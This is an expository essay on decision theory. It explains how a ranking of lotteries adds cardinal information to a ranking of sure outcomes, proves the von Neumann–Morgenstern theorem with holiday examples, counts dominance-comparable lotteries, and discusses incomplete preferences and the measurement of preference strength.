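# Preferences over lotteries and preferences over outcomes, and how actions are given probability distributions

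## Outcomes, lotteries and acts

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what the results will be. A standard first example is a woman who must decide whether to take an umbrella on a long walk without knowing whether it will rain. She would prefer to have it if it rains and to leave it at home if it doesn't.

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk can easily rank the possible outcomes if she imagines each as certain. Walking dry with her hands free is best, walking dry with an umbrella to carry is next, and getting wet is worst. But this ranking doesn't settle what she should do, because leaving the umbrella at home could lead to the best outcome or the worst, and she has to weigh that gamble against the middling outcome the umbrella would secure. This raises the questions of what a ranking of gambles contains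 that a ranking of sure outcomes lacks, and where the probabilities in her gamble come from. A lottery ticket may have its odds printed on it, but she has to get the odds for her choice from what she believes about the weather and umbrellas.

People easily confuse the two questions. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a post on an online forum, reports that its author asked there how to evaluate a probability distribution over outcomes and often got replies about which distribution to use.

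### The terms, applied to the umbrella

An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, described in every respect that matters to the person choosing. For now, the walk has the three outcomes she has just ranked. A *state* is a way the world may be that she does not control and may not know, such as rain or no rain. An *act* is one of her options represented as a function from states to outcomes, so it pairs each state with the outcome she would get in it. "Action" is the everyday word for what she does, such as picking up the umbrella. Her two acts fit in a small table.

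| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying an umbrella | dry, carrying an umbrella |
| Leave the umbrella | wet | dry, hands free |

This way of laying out a choice goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. Savage wrote "consequence" where most later writers say "outcome", and he let the word cover anything a person could care about, including money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God. He treated an act as a function because he saw no point in distinguishing two acts that had the same consequence in every state.

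A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. It assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome. Once the walker has probabilities for the states, each of her acts yields a lottery, called the act's *induced distribution*. The probability of each outcome is the total probability of the states in which the act leads to it. If she leaves the umbrella, her probability of getting wet is the probability of rain, and her probability of walking dry with her hands free is the probability of a dry day. If she takes it, both states lead to the same outcome, so her lottery is a sure one.

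An act specifies which outcome occurs in each state, while a lottery specifies only how probable each outcome is. A bet that pays if a fair coin lands heads and a bet that pays the same sum if it lands tails are therefore different acts with the same lottery. Anyone who ranks only lotteries has to rank the two bets equally.

*Preference* is a comparative attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Many economists identify preference with what a person would in fact choose. Savage leaned towards this view because he distrusted introspection and wanted decisions between acts to reveal preferences. Most philosophers regard preference as a judgment that explains the choice. On either view, preferences form a ranking only if they are complete and transitive. They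 are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as well as A and C at least as well as B, she likes C at least as well as A. Completeness is more doubtful than transitivity when the options are very different. For example, it is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

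### What the numbers record

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. How much information these numbers carry depends on what she has ranked. *Ordinal information* is only about which of two things she prefers. On Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, for example, topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. *Cardinal information* is about the ratios of utility differences. On a temperature scale, for example, the gap between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and it is still twice as large when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. This kind of conversion, which replaces u with a·u + b where a is greater than 0, is called a *positive affine transformation*, and it preserves cardinal information.

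Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, ranks acts by a weighted average:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o)·u(o)

Here u(o) is the utility of outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of o supposing the person chooses A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The question about gambles and sure results concerns u(o), and the question about where an action's probabilities come from concerns P_A(o).

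Take u(o) first. Write p for the probability of rain. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is just u(carrying), since that outcome is certain, and the expected utility of leaving it is p·u(wet) + (1 − p)·u(free). A line of algebra shows that taking the umbrella is better exactly when

p > [u(free) − u(carrying)] / [u(free) − u(wet)]

The right-hand side is a ratio of utility differences. If the walker adds a constant to all her utilities, it cancels in the subtractions, and if she multiplies them all by a positive number, that cancels in the division. Other changes that preserve the order of her utilities can change the ratio, and so her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes in the same order but produce different ratios. With 10 for walking free, 5 for carrying the umbrella and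 0 for getting wet, the ratio is one half. With 8, 4 and 2, it is two thirds. The first walker therefore takes the umbrella when the probability of rain is above one half, while the second, who minds getting wet less in comparison with carrying the umbrella, takes it only when the probability is above two thirds. If both put the probability of rain between those thresholds, the first is right to take the umbrella and the second is right to leave it behind.

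So the formula needs cardinal information, but a ranking of three sure outcomes is only ordinal. Decision theorists disagree about what the extra information is. The ratio may show how strongly the walker wants to stay dry compared with how much she wants her hands free. It may also reflect her attitude to taking chances. In either case, it concerns only her own preferences. Utility is not a quantity of money or, for most present-day writers, of pleasure, and a utility of 10 for her cannot be compared with a utility of 10 for somebody else.

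P_A(o) also needs interpreting. Many theorists read it as the person's own degree of belief, others as an objective chance or as the degree of belief that her evidence warrants, and the formula is compatible with all three. There are also two ways to suppose that she chooses A. She might ask what she would expect if she learned that she had chosen it, or what would follow if she brought it about and everything outside its influence stayed the same. The two readings agree in the umbrella case, because picking up an umbrella neither changes the weather nor gives her evidence about it. They differ when an action is evidence of something that it does not cause.

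### Three kinds of thing to rank

The main frameworks in decision theory differ in what they take a person to be ranking in the first place.

In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory, people rank lotteries whose probabilities are already given, as they are in roulette. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed under what conditions such a ranking determines cardinal utilities. But a walker deciding whether to leave her umbrella at home must work out which lottery corresponds to that act before she can apply the theory.

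In Savage's framework, a person ranks acts. Each act assigns an outcome to each state, but the states come with no probabilities. Savage derived both the person's utilities for outcomes and her probabilities for states from her ranking, provided it is sufficiently orderly.

In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, people rank propositions, so a single ranking includes "it rains", "I get wet" and "I take the umbrella". An action is a proposition that the person can make true, and its value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by the probability of each given the action.

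Von Neumann and Morgenstern could treat a sure outcome as a lottery with only one possible outcome, and Savage treated it as an act with the same outcome in every state. Jeffrey did not need sure outcomes, because in his theory any proposition, however detailed, divides into more detailed ones. The contrast between ranking gambles and ranking sure outcomes is therefore clearest with lotteries, because there the ranking of sure outcomes is part of the ranking of gambles.

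### How much a description must include

The definition of an outcome required it to be "described in every respect that matters to the person choosing", and "wet" does not meet that standard. Suppose that a strong wind turns umbrellas inside out, so that in wind and rain the walker gets wet whichever act she chooses, and that she finds being wet in a wind much worse than being wet in still air. If she takes the umbrella, she gets wet only when there is wind. If she leaves it, she may get wet with or without wind, so being wet is less bad on average. "Wet" therefore has no single utility that is right for both acts. The utility of being wet after leaving the umbrella also depends on how probable wind is when it rains, so u(wet), which was supposed to represent only her preferences, would depend partly on a probability.

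The solution is to split "wet" into "wet in a wind" and "wet in still air", and to split the other outcomes in the same way if she also minds wind on a dry walk. She has to divide the states too, because taking the umbrella had no definite outcome in the rain when the table had only one column for it. Savage's remedy for this kind of ignorance was to distinguish more states until every act has exactly one outcome in each. He also required that the desirability of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2014) explains in *Decision Theory* that without this requirement, we could not replace each outcome in the table with a single utility and then take the average.

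In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses a test from the decision theorist James Joyce for whether an outcome is described fully enough. The description is incomplete if the person would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Thoma applies the test to a choice between staying in her home town and spending a year on a boat in the Caribbean. "Life on a boat, no storm damage" fails because she also cares whether she will have enough money for the year, and even about the exact amount. "I drink lemonade this weekend", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fails for anyone who likes lemonade better on hot days. Adding the weather may not be enough either, if the drinker also cares whether the friend sharing the jug would rather have had cocoa. Jeffrey settled the matter by defining an outcome as the conjunction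 of an act and a state.

Tables made to this standard quickly grow too large for anyone to fill in for a real decision. Savage considered taking the entire history of the universe as the object of a person's uncertainty but found the idea too vague to use. He recommended "small worlds" tailored to the problem, though he admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing them. According to Thoma, Joyce holds that a person may rationally use a small world to the extent that she has good reason to believe the full problem would have the same solution. Bradley adds that a feature is useful to include if the choice is sensitive to it and the person can judge it. For example, the umbrella table should include rain but not a dust storm on Mars.

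Describing outcomes finely creates another problem, which is harder to deal with because it isn't a matter of effort. Imagine someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. The usual objection is that she will swap a for b, swap b for c, and then pay a little to swap c for a, which leaves her where she started but with less money. She could answer that "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different outcomes, and that she cares about the difference. Under that description, her preferences are not circular. But anyone could defend any pattern of choice this way, and then the conditions that decision theorists place on preferences would rule nothing out. A description has to include everything the person cares about for the formula to work, but the conditions can rule something out only if there is some limit on which differences she can reasonably care about.

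## What a ranking of gambles adds to a ranking of three holidays

Suppose a traveller can spend a week in August at the beach, on a city break or at home, and prefers them in that order. Each option's description includes everything about the week that matters to her. Her ranking of sure outcomes is complete because it covers all three pairs.

Now suppose she may enter one of two prize draws. The first gives her a 50% chance of the beach, the second a 70% chance of the city, and in both she stays at home if she loses. Set u(beach) = 1 and u(home) = 0. The beach draw then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the city draw has an expected utility of 0.7·u(city). The city draw is better exactly when u(city) is above 5/7, or about 0.714. If u(city) is 0.8, the city draw's expected utility is 0.56 and she should enter it. If u(city) is 0.6, the city draw's expected utility is 0.42 and she should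 enter the beach draw. Her ranking of the three holidays is the same in both cases, so that ranking alone doesn't determine which draw she should enter.

At the beginning of the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that a number like 0.8 could mean anything here. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that they thought people's choices reveal only ordinal information. If choices between sure things were the only evidence, 0.8 and 0.6 would describe the same traveller equally well, and the expected utility formula would recommend either draw, depending on which number we used. The philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered the solution in a simpler form. They looked at what a person chooses when she is uncertain of the result as well as when she is certain.

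### The indifference test

The traveller chooses between the city for certain and a gamble that gives her the beach with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the city when p is 0 and the gamble when p is 1, and she is indifferent at some probability in between. The gamble's expected utility is p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p, so the probability at which she is indifferent is her u(city).

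Few people could name the probability outright, but we can find it with yes-or-no questions. We first ask the traveller whether she prefers the city to the gamble with p = 1/2. If she does, u(city) is above 1/2, and if she prefers the gamble, it is below. We then repeat the question with p at the midpoint of the remaining range. Here are the answers of a traveller whose u(city) is 0.8.

| Question | Chance of the beach in the gamble | She prefers | u(city) lies between |
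|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | the city | 1/2 and 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | the city | 3/4 and 1 |
| 3 | 7/8 | the gamble | 3/4 and 7/8 |
| 4 | 13/16 | the gamble | 3/4 and 13/16 |
| 5 | 25/32 | the city | 25/32 and 13/16 |
| 6 | 51/64 | the city | 51/64 and 13/16 |
| 7 | 103/128 | the gamble | 102/128 and 103/128 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers locate u(city) to within 1/128. This traveller could have chosen her prize draw after the second question, because her answers had put u(city) above 3/4, which is more than 5/7. Someone whose u(city) lies between 91/128 and 92/128 still wouldn't know which draw to choose after the seventh, because 5/7 falls inside that range. She would do better to compare the city directly with a 5/7 chance of the beach.

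The same method covers holidays outside the original range. If she prefers a safari to the beach, we find the gamble between the safari and home that she likes exactly as much as the beach. If the safari has a probability of 1/2 in that gamble, then 1 = ½·u(safari), so the safari has a utility of 2. If a week in hospital is worse than staying at home, we find the gamble between the beach and the hospital that she likes exactly as much as home. For m outcomes, Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, counts one question for the ranking and at most m − 2 more for matching probabilities, since the best and worst outcomes already have the values 1 and 0. With yes-or-no questions, finding each of those probabilities takes seven answers at the precision used here.

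The test assumes the expected utility formula and runs it backwards, from choices to utilities, much as a thermometer relies on an assumption about how mercury expands. The test is not circular, even as an answer to people who doubted the formula, because the traveller's other choices can contradict the assumption. Once her matching probability has set u(city) at 0.8, the formula predicts her choice between any two gambles over the three holidays, and her actual choices might not fit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which conditions a ranking of gambles must meet for the predictions to hold.

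### The four axioms

Let P, Q and R be lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, and let α be a number strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture αP + (1 − α)R is the lottery that gives each outcome α times its probability in P plus (1 − α) times its probability in R. The axioms are as follows.

- *Completeness* and *transitivity*: the person's ranking meets these two conditions for all lotteries, as well as for sure outcomes.
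- *Continuity*: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then she is indifferent between Q and some mixture of P and R.
- *Independence*: she prefers P to Q exactly when she prefers αP + (1 − α)R to αQ + (1 − α)R, and she is indifferent between P and Q exactly when she is indifferent between the mixtures.

According to the theorem, her ranking of lotteries satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries P and Q, she likes P at least as well as Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's.

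Completeness now requires the traveller to compare every pair of lotteries, not just three pairs of holidays. For example, she must compare the city with every possible chance of the beach.

Continuity rules out preferences that treat one outcome as infinitely more important than another. Someone might prefer the beach to the city but take the city over any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion risk of staying at home. Her ranking is orderly, but the indifference test fails because no probability of getting the beach makes the gamble exactly as good as the city.

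The independence axiom gives the turning point of 5/7 without any utilities. The city draw is a mixture of "the city for certain", with weight 0.7, and "home for certain", with weight 0.3. The beach draw is a mixture, with the same weights, of a 5/7 chance of the beach and "home for certain", because 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. By independence, she must therefore prefer the city draw exactly when she prefers the city to a 5/7 chance of the beach.

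The case for the axiom is that the 0.3 chance of staying at home is common to both draws. If that chance comes up, her choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, she is left with the choice between the city and the 5/7 gamble. This reasoning depends on a lottery giving her only one of its outcomes, so that she never has the beach and the city in the same August. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) contrasts lotteries with mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, for which few people's preferences obey the axiom. Somebody may prefer milk to sugar on its own and still prefer sugar to milk in coffee, since she drinks the ingredients together. Despite this case for the axiom, many people's choices between gambles break it too, most famously in an example due to the economist Maurice Allais.

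*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. A compound lottery has another lottery among its prizes, such as a raffle whose prize is a ticket for a second raffle. The axiom requires a person to be indifferent between any two arrangements that give the same final outcomes with the same probabilities. The list above doesn't need this axiom because the assumption is built into the definition of a mixture. A lottery consists only of final probabilities, so a 70% chance of an 80% chance of the beach is a 56% chance of the beach. As a result, a ranking of lotteries can't represent a traveller's like or dislike of the suspense of two draws unless the outcomes include that suspense.

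### The proof, step by step

Suppose the traveller's ranking satisfies the four axioms. Let L(p) be the lottery that gives her the beach (her best outcome) with probability p and home (her worst) with probability 1 − p.

The first step is to show that a higher chance of the beach is always better, so that she prefers L(p) to L(q) whenever p is greater than q. She prefers the beach to home. Mixing each with home, with weight p on the original, turns the beach into L(p) and leaves home unchanged, so by independence she prefers L(p) to home. That covers the case where q is 0. If q is above 0, L(q) is itself a mixture of L(p), with weight q/p, and home. For example, a 30% chance of the beach is an equal mixture of a 60% chance and no chance. Mixing L(p) and home each with L(p), with weight 1 − q/p on the original, leaves L(p) unchanged and turns home into L(q), so by independence she prefers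 L(p) to L(q). Bonanno's version of independence is weaker, so he makes this result a separate axiom, which he calls monotonicity.

Next, we match each outcome with an equally good gamble. Continuity implies that some probability p makes L(p) exactly as good as the city, and the first step implies that only one does. We call this probability u(city). The beach matches L(1) and home matches L(0), so their utilities are 1 and 0.

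We can then replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. If u(city) is 0.8, the city is exactly as good to her as an 80% chance of the beach. The city draw gives a 70% chance of the city, and by independence she is indifferent to replacing the city with that gamble. The draw is therefore exactly as good as L(0.56), because 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With more than three outcomes, we make the replacements one at a time, and by transitivity she is indifferent between the first lottery and the last. In general, a lottery P is exactly as good as L(Σ P(o)·u(o)), where the sum is P's expected utility.

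Comparing P and Q now means comparing two chances of the beach. By the first step, the larger chance is better, so she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, because expected utilities are numbers and the expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected utilities.

### Why only the zero and the unit are arbitrary

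The proof set the beach at 1 and home at 0, but the traveller's preferences don't require those numbers. If we replace u with v = a·u + b, where a is positive, each lottery's expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b, because its probabilities add up to 1. The order of the lotteries stays the same.

No other change is possible. Suppose that u and v both represent her ranking in the way the theorem describes. She is indifferent between the city and L(p) for exactly one p, so both functions must give the city and L(p) the same expected utility:

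u(city) = p·u(beach) + (1 − p)·u(home)

v(city) = p·v(beach) + (1 − p)·v(home)

Solving the first equation for p gives

p = [u(city) − u(home)] / [u(beach) − u(home)]

and the second gives the same ratio with v in place of u. The two ratios are therefore equal, for the city and for any other outcome. Rearranging the equality gives v = a·u + b, with

a = [v(beach) − v(home)] / [u(beach) − u(home)]

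which is positive because both functions put the beach above home. The constant b is v(home) − a·u(home). So her utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation, and the ranking of lotteries contains cardinal information. The single number that her ranking of holidays lacked is a ratio of utility differences.

For example, 0, 0.8 and 1 could become 10, 26 and 30 without changing any choice. Squaring the original numbers gives 0, 0.64 and 1. This keeps the three holidays in order but lowers the city draw's expected utility to 0.448, below the beach draw's 0.5.

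Someone could square every lottery's expected utility without changing the order of the lotteries, because none of the numbers is negative. But a gamble's number would then no longer be the average of the numbers of its outcomes. The theorem's uniqueness result applies to utilities that are averaged in this way. Whether those utilities also measure how strongly the traveller prefers one holiday to another is a separate question.

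### How many comparisons a ranking of outcomes settles

The traveller's ranking of holidays is enough to compare some gambles. She can prefer a 60% chance of the beach to a 60% chance of the city without knowing u(city). In such cases one lottery *stochastically dominates* the other, which means that for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of that outcome or something better. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, call the principle that dominating lotteries are better one of the most widely accepted in decision theory. The principle also holds in several alternatives to expected utility theory.

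To see why a ranking of outcomes settles these comparisons and no others, number the outcomes from o₁, the worst, to oₙ, the best, and rewrite the expected utility of P as

EU(P) = u(o₁) + Σ [u(oₖ) − u(oₖ₋₁)]·P(oₖ or better)

where k runs from 2 to n. Everyone starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each upward step in utility, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far. If she strictly prefers each outcome to the one below it, all the steps are positive. When P has at least as high a chance as Q of reaching every level, its expected utility can't be lower, however large or small the steps are. But if Q has the higher chance of reaching even one level, a utility function with an enormous step at that level and tiny steps elsewhere makes Q better. In the prize draws, the city draw has the higher chance of the city or better, 70% against 50%, and the beach draw has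 the higher chance of the beach, 50% against none. Neither dominates.

One way to measure what the ranking of outcomes leaves out is to draw two lotteries at random and find the probability that one dominates the other. If every lottery over n outcomes is equally likely, this probability is exactly 2/n.

We can draw a lottery in this way by marking n − 1 points uniformly at random on a line from 0 to 1. The lengths of the n resulting pieces, from left to right, are the probabilities of the outcomes from worst to best. The position of the first mark is then the chance of the worst outcome, the position of the second is the chance of one of the two worst, and so on. So the cumulative probabilities are the order statistics of n − 1 uniform draws, meaning the draws sorted from smallest to largest. P dominates Q when each of P's marks lies to the left of the corresponding mark of Q, because P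 is then less likely than Q to give one of the k worst outcomes, for every k from 1 to n − 1.

Now put both sets of marks on one line and read off the letters from left to right, writing P for a mark of P's and Q for a mark of Q's. All sequences with n − 1 of each letter are equally likely. P dominates Q exactly when, at every point in the sequence, at least as many P's as Q's have appeared. For three holidays there are six sequences:

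- PPQQ and PQPQ, where P dominates
- QQPP and QPQP, where Q dominates
- PQQP and QPPQ, where neither does

The share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3. If P is the beach draw and Q is the city draw, both of P's marks are at 0.5, and Q's are at 0.3 and 1. In order, the marks give QPPQ, one of the two undecided patterns.

For larger n, let m be n − 1. There are C(2m, m) ways to arrange m P's and m Q's. To count the arrangements in which the Q's get ahead at some point, we find the first place where they lead by one and swap P's and Q's after it. This gives a sequence with m + 1 Q's and m − 1 P's. Every such sequence comes from exactly one original, because the Q's must take the lead somewhere and the swap can be undone from the first place they do. There are m/(m + 1) times C(2m, m) of these sequences, so the Q's never lead in the remaining 1/(m + 1), or 1/n, of the original arrangements. The number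 of arrangements in which they never lead is the Catalan number C(2m, m)/(m + 1). By symmetry, Q dominates P in another 1/n of cases. Ties have probability zero, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/n.

| Number of outcomes | Share of random pairs that the ranking of outcomes settles |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/5 |

*The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (2019) also uses Catalan numbers to study this problem, and gives a simple example of two lotteries that can't be ranked from the order of the outcomes alone. In terms of holidays, one lottery gives each of the three a one-third chance, and the other is a coin toss between home and the beach. The first is better when u(city) is above 1/2.

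The figure doesn't depend on all lotteries being equally likely. *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization* (2024) proves an exact theorem about one ordering of probability vectors, assuming only that the distribution is smooth and treats all outcomes alike. A short argument shows why this symmetry is enough here. The n differences between each outcome's probability in P and its probability in Q add up to zero. P dominates Q if the running total of these differences, from the best outcome down, never falls below zero. If the differences are written in order around a circle, then, barring ties, exactly one of the n starting points has this property, the one just after the running total reaches its lowest point. When the draw treats all outcomes alike, the best outcome is equally likely to be at any of the n places, so the chance that P dominates Q is again 1/n.

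New information can also reverse some dominance rankings. Suppose that P gives home 10%, the city 50% and the beach 40%, while Q gives home 50%, the city 10% and the beach 40%. P dominates. But if the traveller learned that whichever lottery she picked would not leave her at home, P would give her a 4/9 chance of the beach and Q a 4/5 chance, so Q would dominate. The hazard rate order is stricter because it requires one lottery to keep dominating the other however many of the worst outcomes such news rules out. According to *On the restrictiveness of the hazard rate order* (2020), with n outcomes, one random lottery ranks above another in this order with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The order therefore ranks half of all pairs, in one direction or the other, when there are three outcomes, and one pair in 256 when there are ten.

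Real options aren't random draws. People tend to discard dominated options before they deliberate, so the choices they find hard are mostly ones that their ranking of outcomes leaves open. The figure 2/n is therefore better read as a measure of how much information that ranking contains. A complete ranking of lotteries that obeys the axioms adds n − 2 numbers, one for each outcome between the best and the worst, and these settle every pair.

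### Rankings of lotteries with gaps

The traveller may not have a precise u(city). Suppose she is sure she prefers the city to any gamble with less than a 60% chance of the beach, and sure she prefers the gamble when the chance is above 80%. She has no view about gambles between those figures, however long she thinks about it. Her ranking of lotteries is then incomplete, even though her ranking of the three holidays is complete.

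This is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between the two prize draws, raising the chance of the city from 70% to 75% would make her prefer the city draw. With her actual preferences, the improved draw is better only if u(city) is above 2/3, and she has no view about whether it is.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy and colleagues report. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without the completeness axiom. He thought that none of the axioms described people accurately, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

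Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference the person does have. For the traveller, u(city) = 0.7 works. But this function gives the beach draw 0.5 and the city draw 0.49, so it ranks the beach draw higher, although she has no preference between them. The function alone doesn't show which of its rankings are hers. Later writers therefore used a set of utility functions, and counted P as at least as good as Q exactly when every function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility. Her set contains the functions with u(city) between 0.6 and 0.8. All of them rank a 70% chance of the city above a 40% chance of the beach and below a 60% chance of the beach. Some rank it above a 50% chance of the beach and others rank it below, so she has no preference between those two.

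If the set contains a single function, the ranking is complete and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies. If it contains every function that puts the beach above the city and the city above home, they all rank two lotteries the same way only when one lottery dominates the other, so the second traveller ranks gambles using only her ranking of holidays.

The set of utility functions is not quite unique, even after allowing for changes of zero and unit. The two functions with u(city) = 0.6 and u(city) = 0.8 give the same ranking as the traveller's whole range between them. This is because expected utility changes in a straight line as u(city) changes, so a gamble that is at least as good as another at both ends is also at least as good in between. In a 2004 paper, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the general result that two sets represent the same ranking exactly when they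 generate the same larger collection of functions through rescaling, adding constants, averaging and taking limits.

Without completeness, continuity has to be restated, because for this traveller no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as the city. The usual replacement is that if P stays at least as good as Q while both change gradually, P is still at least as good at the end point. For finitely many outcomes, this condition, transitivity and independence guarantee a representing set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, proved that a version of the result also holds for countably many outcomes, when each lottery has only finitely many possible results, and that it fails for any larger infinity. He also showed that, in the countable case, a ranking of lotteries respects a given ranking of outcomes exactly when it can be represented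 by a set of functions that all respect that ranking of outcomes.

A set of utility functions can describe one undecided person or several decided ones. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had in mind someone unsure of her future tastes or her attitude to risk. The same mathematics fits a couple who travel together, one with u(city) = 0.6 and the other with 0.8, and who count one gamble as better than another only when both agree. The couple's ranking is incomplete even though each partner's is complete.

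Some philosophers think that gaps of this kind are harder to defend in ethics, where the outcomes are whole populations and the question is which lottery is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues accept that a complete ranking of outcomes need not yield a complete ranking of lotteries, since reasonable attitudes to risk may differ, but they give premises under which it does. The main one, Personal Good, implies that two lotteries are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same quality of life. In a coin toss between two populations, we can replace each population with an equally good one made up of entirely different people, so that nobody could exist on both heads and tails. We can then move everyone from tails to heads. Each person's chances stay the same, but heads now brings one large population and tails brings nobody. We can change any other coin toss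 in the same way, and then compare the two lotteries by comparing their populations on heads. With more equally likely states, the argument extends to all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

Someone who cares about equality in the actual result may reject Personal Good, because it depends only on each person's chances and not on how those chances are correlated. The argument also needs different people to move from one side of the coin to the other. The traveller is a single person choosing for herself, and the argument would not require her to find a precise value for u(city).

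## Measuring strength of preference without gambles

A traveller whose u(city) is 0.8 chooses the city over a coin toss between the beach and home. She may think the city is almost as good as the beach, so the toss offers little to win and much to lose. Or she may place the city halfway between the beach and home but dislike leaving her holiday to chance. The indifference test yields 0.8 in both cases, so it is unclear whether that number measures how strongly she prefers one holiday to another. It is also unclear whether we could learn this from holidays she is sure to get.

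After von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem, economists argued for years about whether utilities drawn from lotteries also measure strength of preference. *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005) recounts some of the history. In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg was among those who separated a person's attitude to risk from the value she gets from an extra unit of something she receives for certain. In 1958, William Baumol distinguished von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility from the index of goodness that nineteenth-century economists had in mind. On this view, utilities drawn from lotteries only summarise choices among lotteries. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that differences in utility could represent differences in strength of preference, and that people's choices could reveal them.

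### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose the numbers v(o) measure how much the traveller values each sure outcome, so that a larger gap in v means a stronger preference. Suppose also that she ranks lotteries by

Σ P(o)·φ(v(o))

where φ is an increasing function that expresses her attitude to risk. If φ is a straight line, she cares only about the average value. If it flattens as value rises, she gives up some average value to avoid risk.

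This is the expected utility formula with u(o) = φ(v(o)). Her choices among lotteries reveal u, but not φ and v separately, because for any v that ranks the outcomes correctly, some increasing φ turns it into u. The three travellers below each have v(home) = 0 and v(beach) = 1.

| v(city) | φ(v) | Step from home to city, compared with step from city to beach | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
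| 0.8 | v | 4 times as large | neutral |
| 0.64 | √v | 1.8 times as large | averse |
| 0.5 | about v^0.32 | equal | more averse |

All three have a u(city) of 0.8 and make the same choice between any two gambles over the holidays. Similarly, someone with u(x) = √x is indifferent between €25 for certain and a coin toss for €100 or nothing, since √25 is half of √100. This may be because each extra euro is worth less to her than the one before, or because she values every euro equally but dislikes risk.

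A rearrangement of the formula can make it look as if gambles do reveal strength. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x)

and therefore

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

The axioms alone don't imply that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. As Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957, the axioms concern only which lottery a person prefers. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, agree that algebra can't give the differences a meaning that the axioms don't. To compare the strengths of her preferences, we would need a further axiom linking even-chance gambles to strength of preference, which would in effect assume that φ is a straight line.

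### Swaps and hesitation

Pareto noticed that a consumer might be able to compare the change from x to w with the change from z to y. He thought these comparisons too imprecise for science. In 1936, the mathematician Franz Alt showed that a sufficiently orderly ranking of such changes determines a utility function whose differences match the ranking. Most economists still dismissed the idea because they thought only introspection could supply the comparisons.

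Suppes and his co-author Muriel Winet proposed using a choice between trades instead. In their 1955 example, a woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, they infer that u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) is larger than u(blender) − u(waxer). She faces no risk, so her attitude to risk can't affect the answer. If she would rather keep what she has, an experimenter would have to make her trade. Baccelli and Mongin don't think this disqualifies the evidence, since experiments on lotteries also put people in artificial situations. The experimenter could also offer the reverse trades, which would be improvements, and infer the original comparison from her choice. Baccelli and Mongin think that, of the methods Suppes considered, only this one yields both real choices and a genuine measure of preference differences.

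The method has a weakness of its own, though. The woman is really choosing between two pairs of appliances, the waffle iron with the waxer and the toaster with the blender. The inference assumes that the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its members:

u(waffle iron) + u(waxer) > u(toaster) + u(blender)

This has the same form as the inequality for even-chance gambles, except that she gets both things instead of one or the other. If she wants the blender mainly to make batter for the waffle iron, adding their separate values gives the wrong total. So swaps remove the effect of risk, but their results can be distorted when people use the things together.

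Hesitation is another possible sign of strength of preference. If someone picks w over x nine times in ten, but y over z only six times in ten, we might infer that the gap between w and x is larger. Savage gave a counterexample in which a boy chooses among a pony, an ordinary bicycle and a better bicycle. The boy wavers between the pony and either bicycle, slightly preferring the pony to the ordinary bicycle and the better bicycle to the pony. But he always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If hesitation measured utility differences, he would waver between the bicycles too, because the two small differences would add up to a small one.

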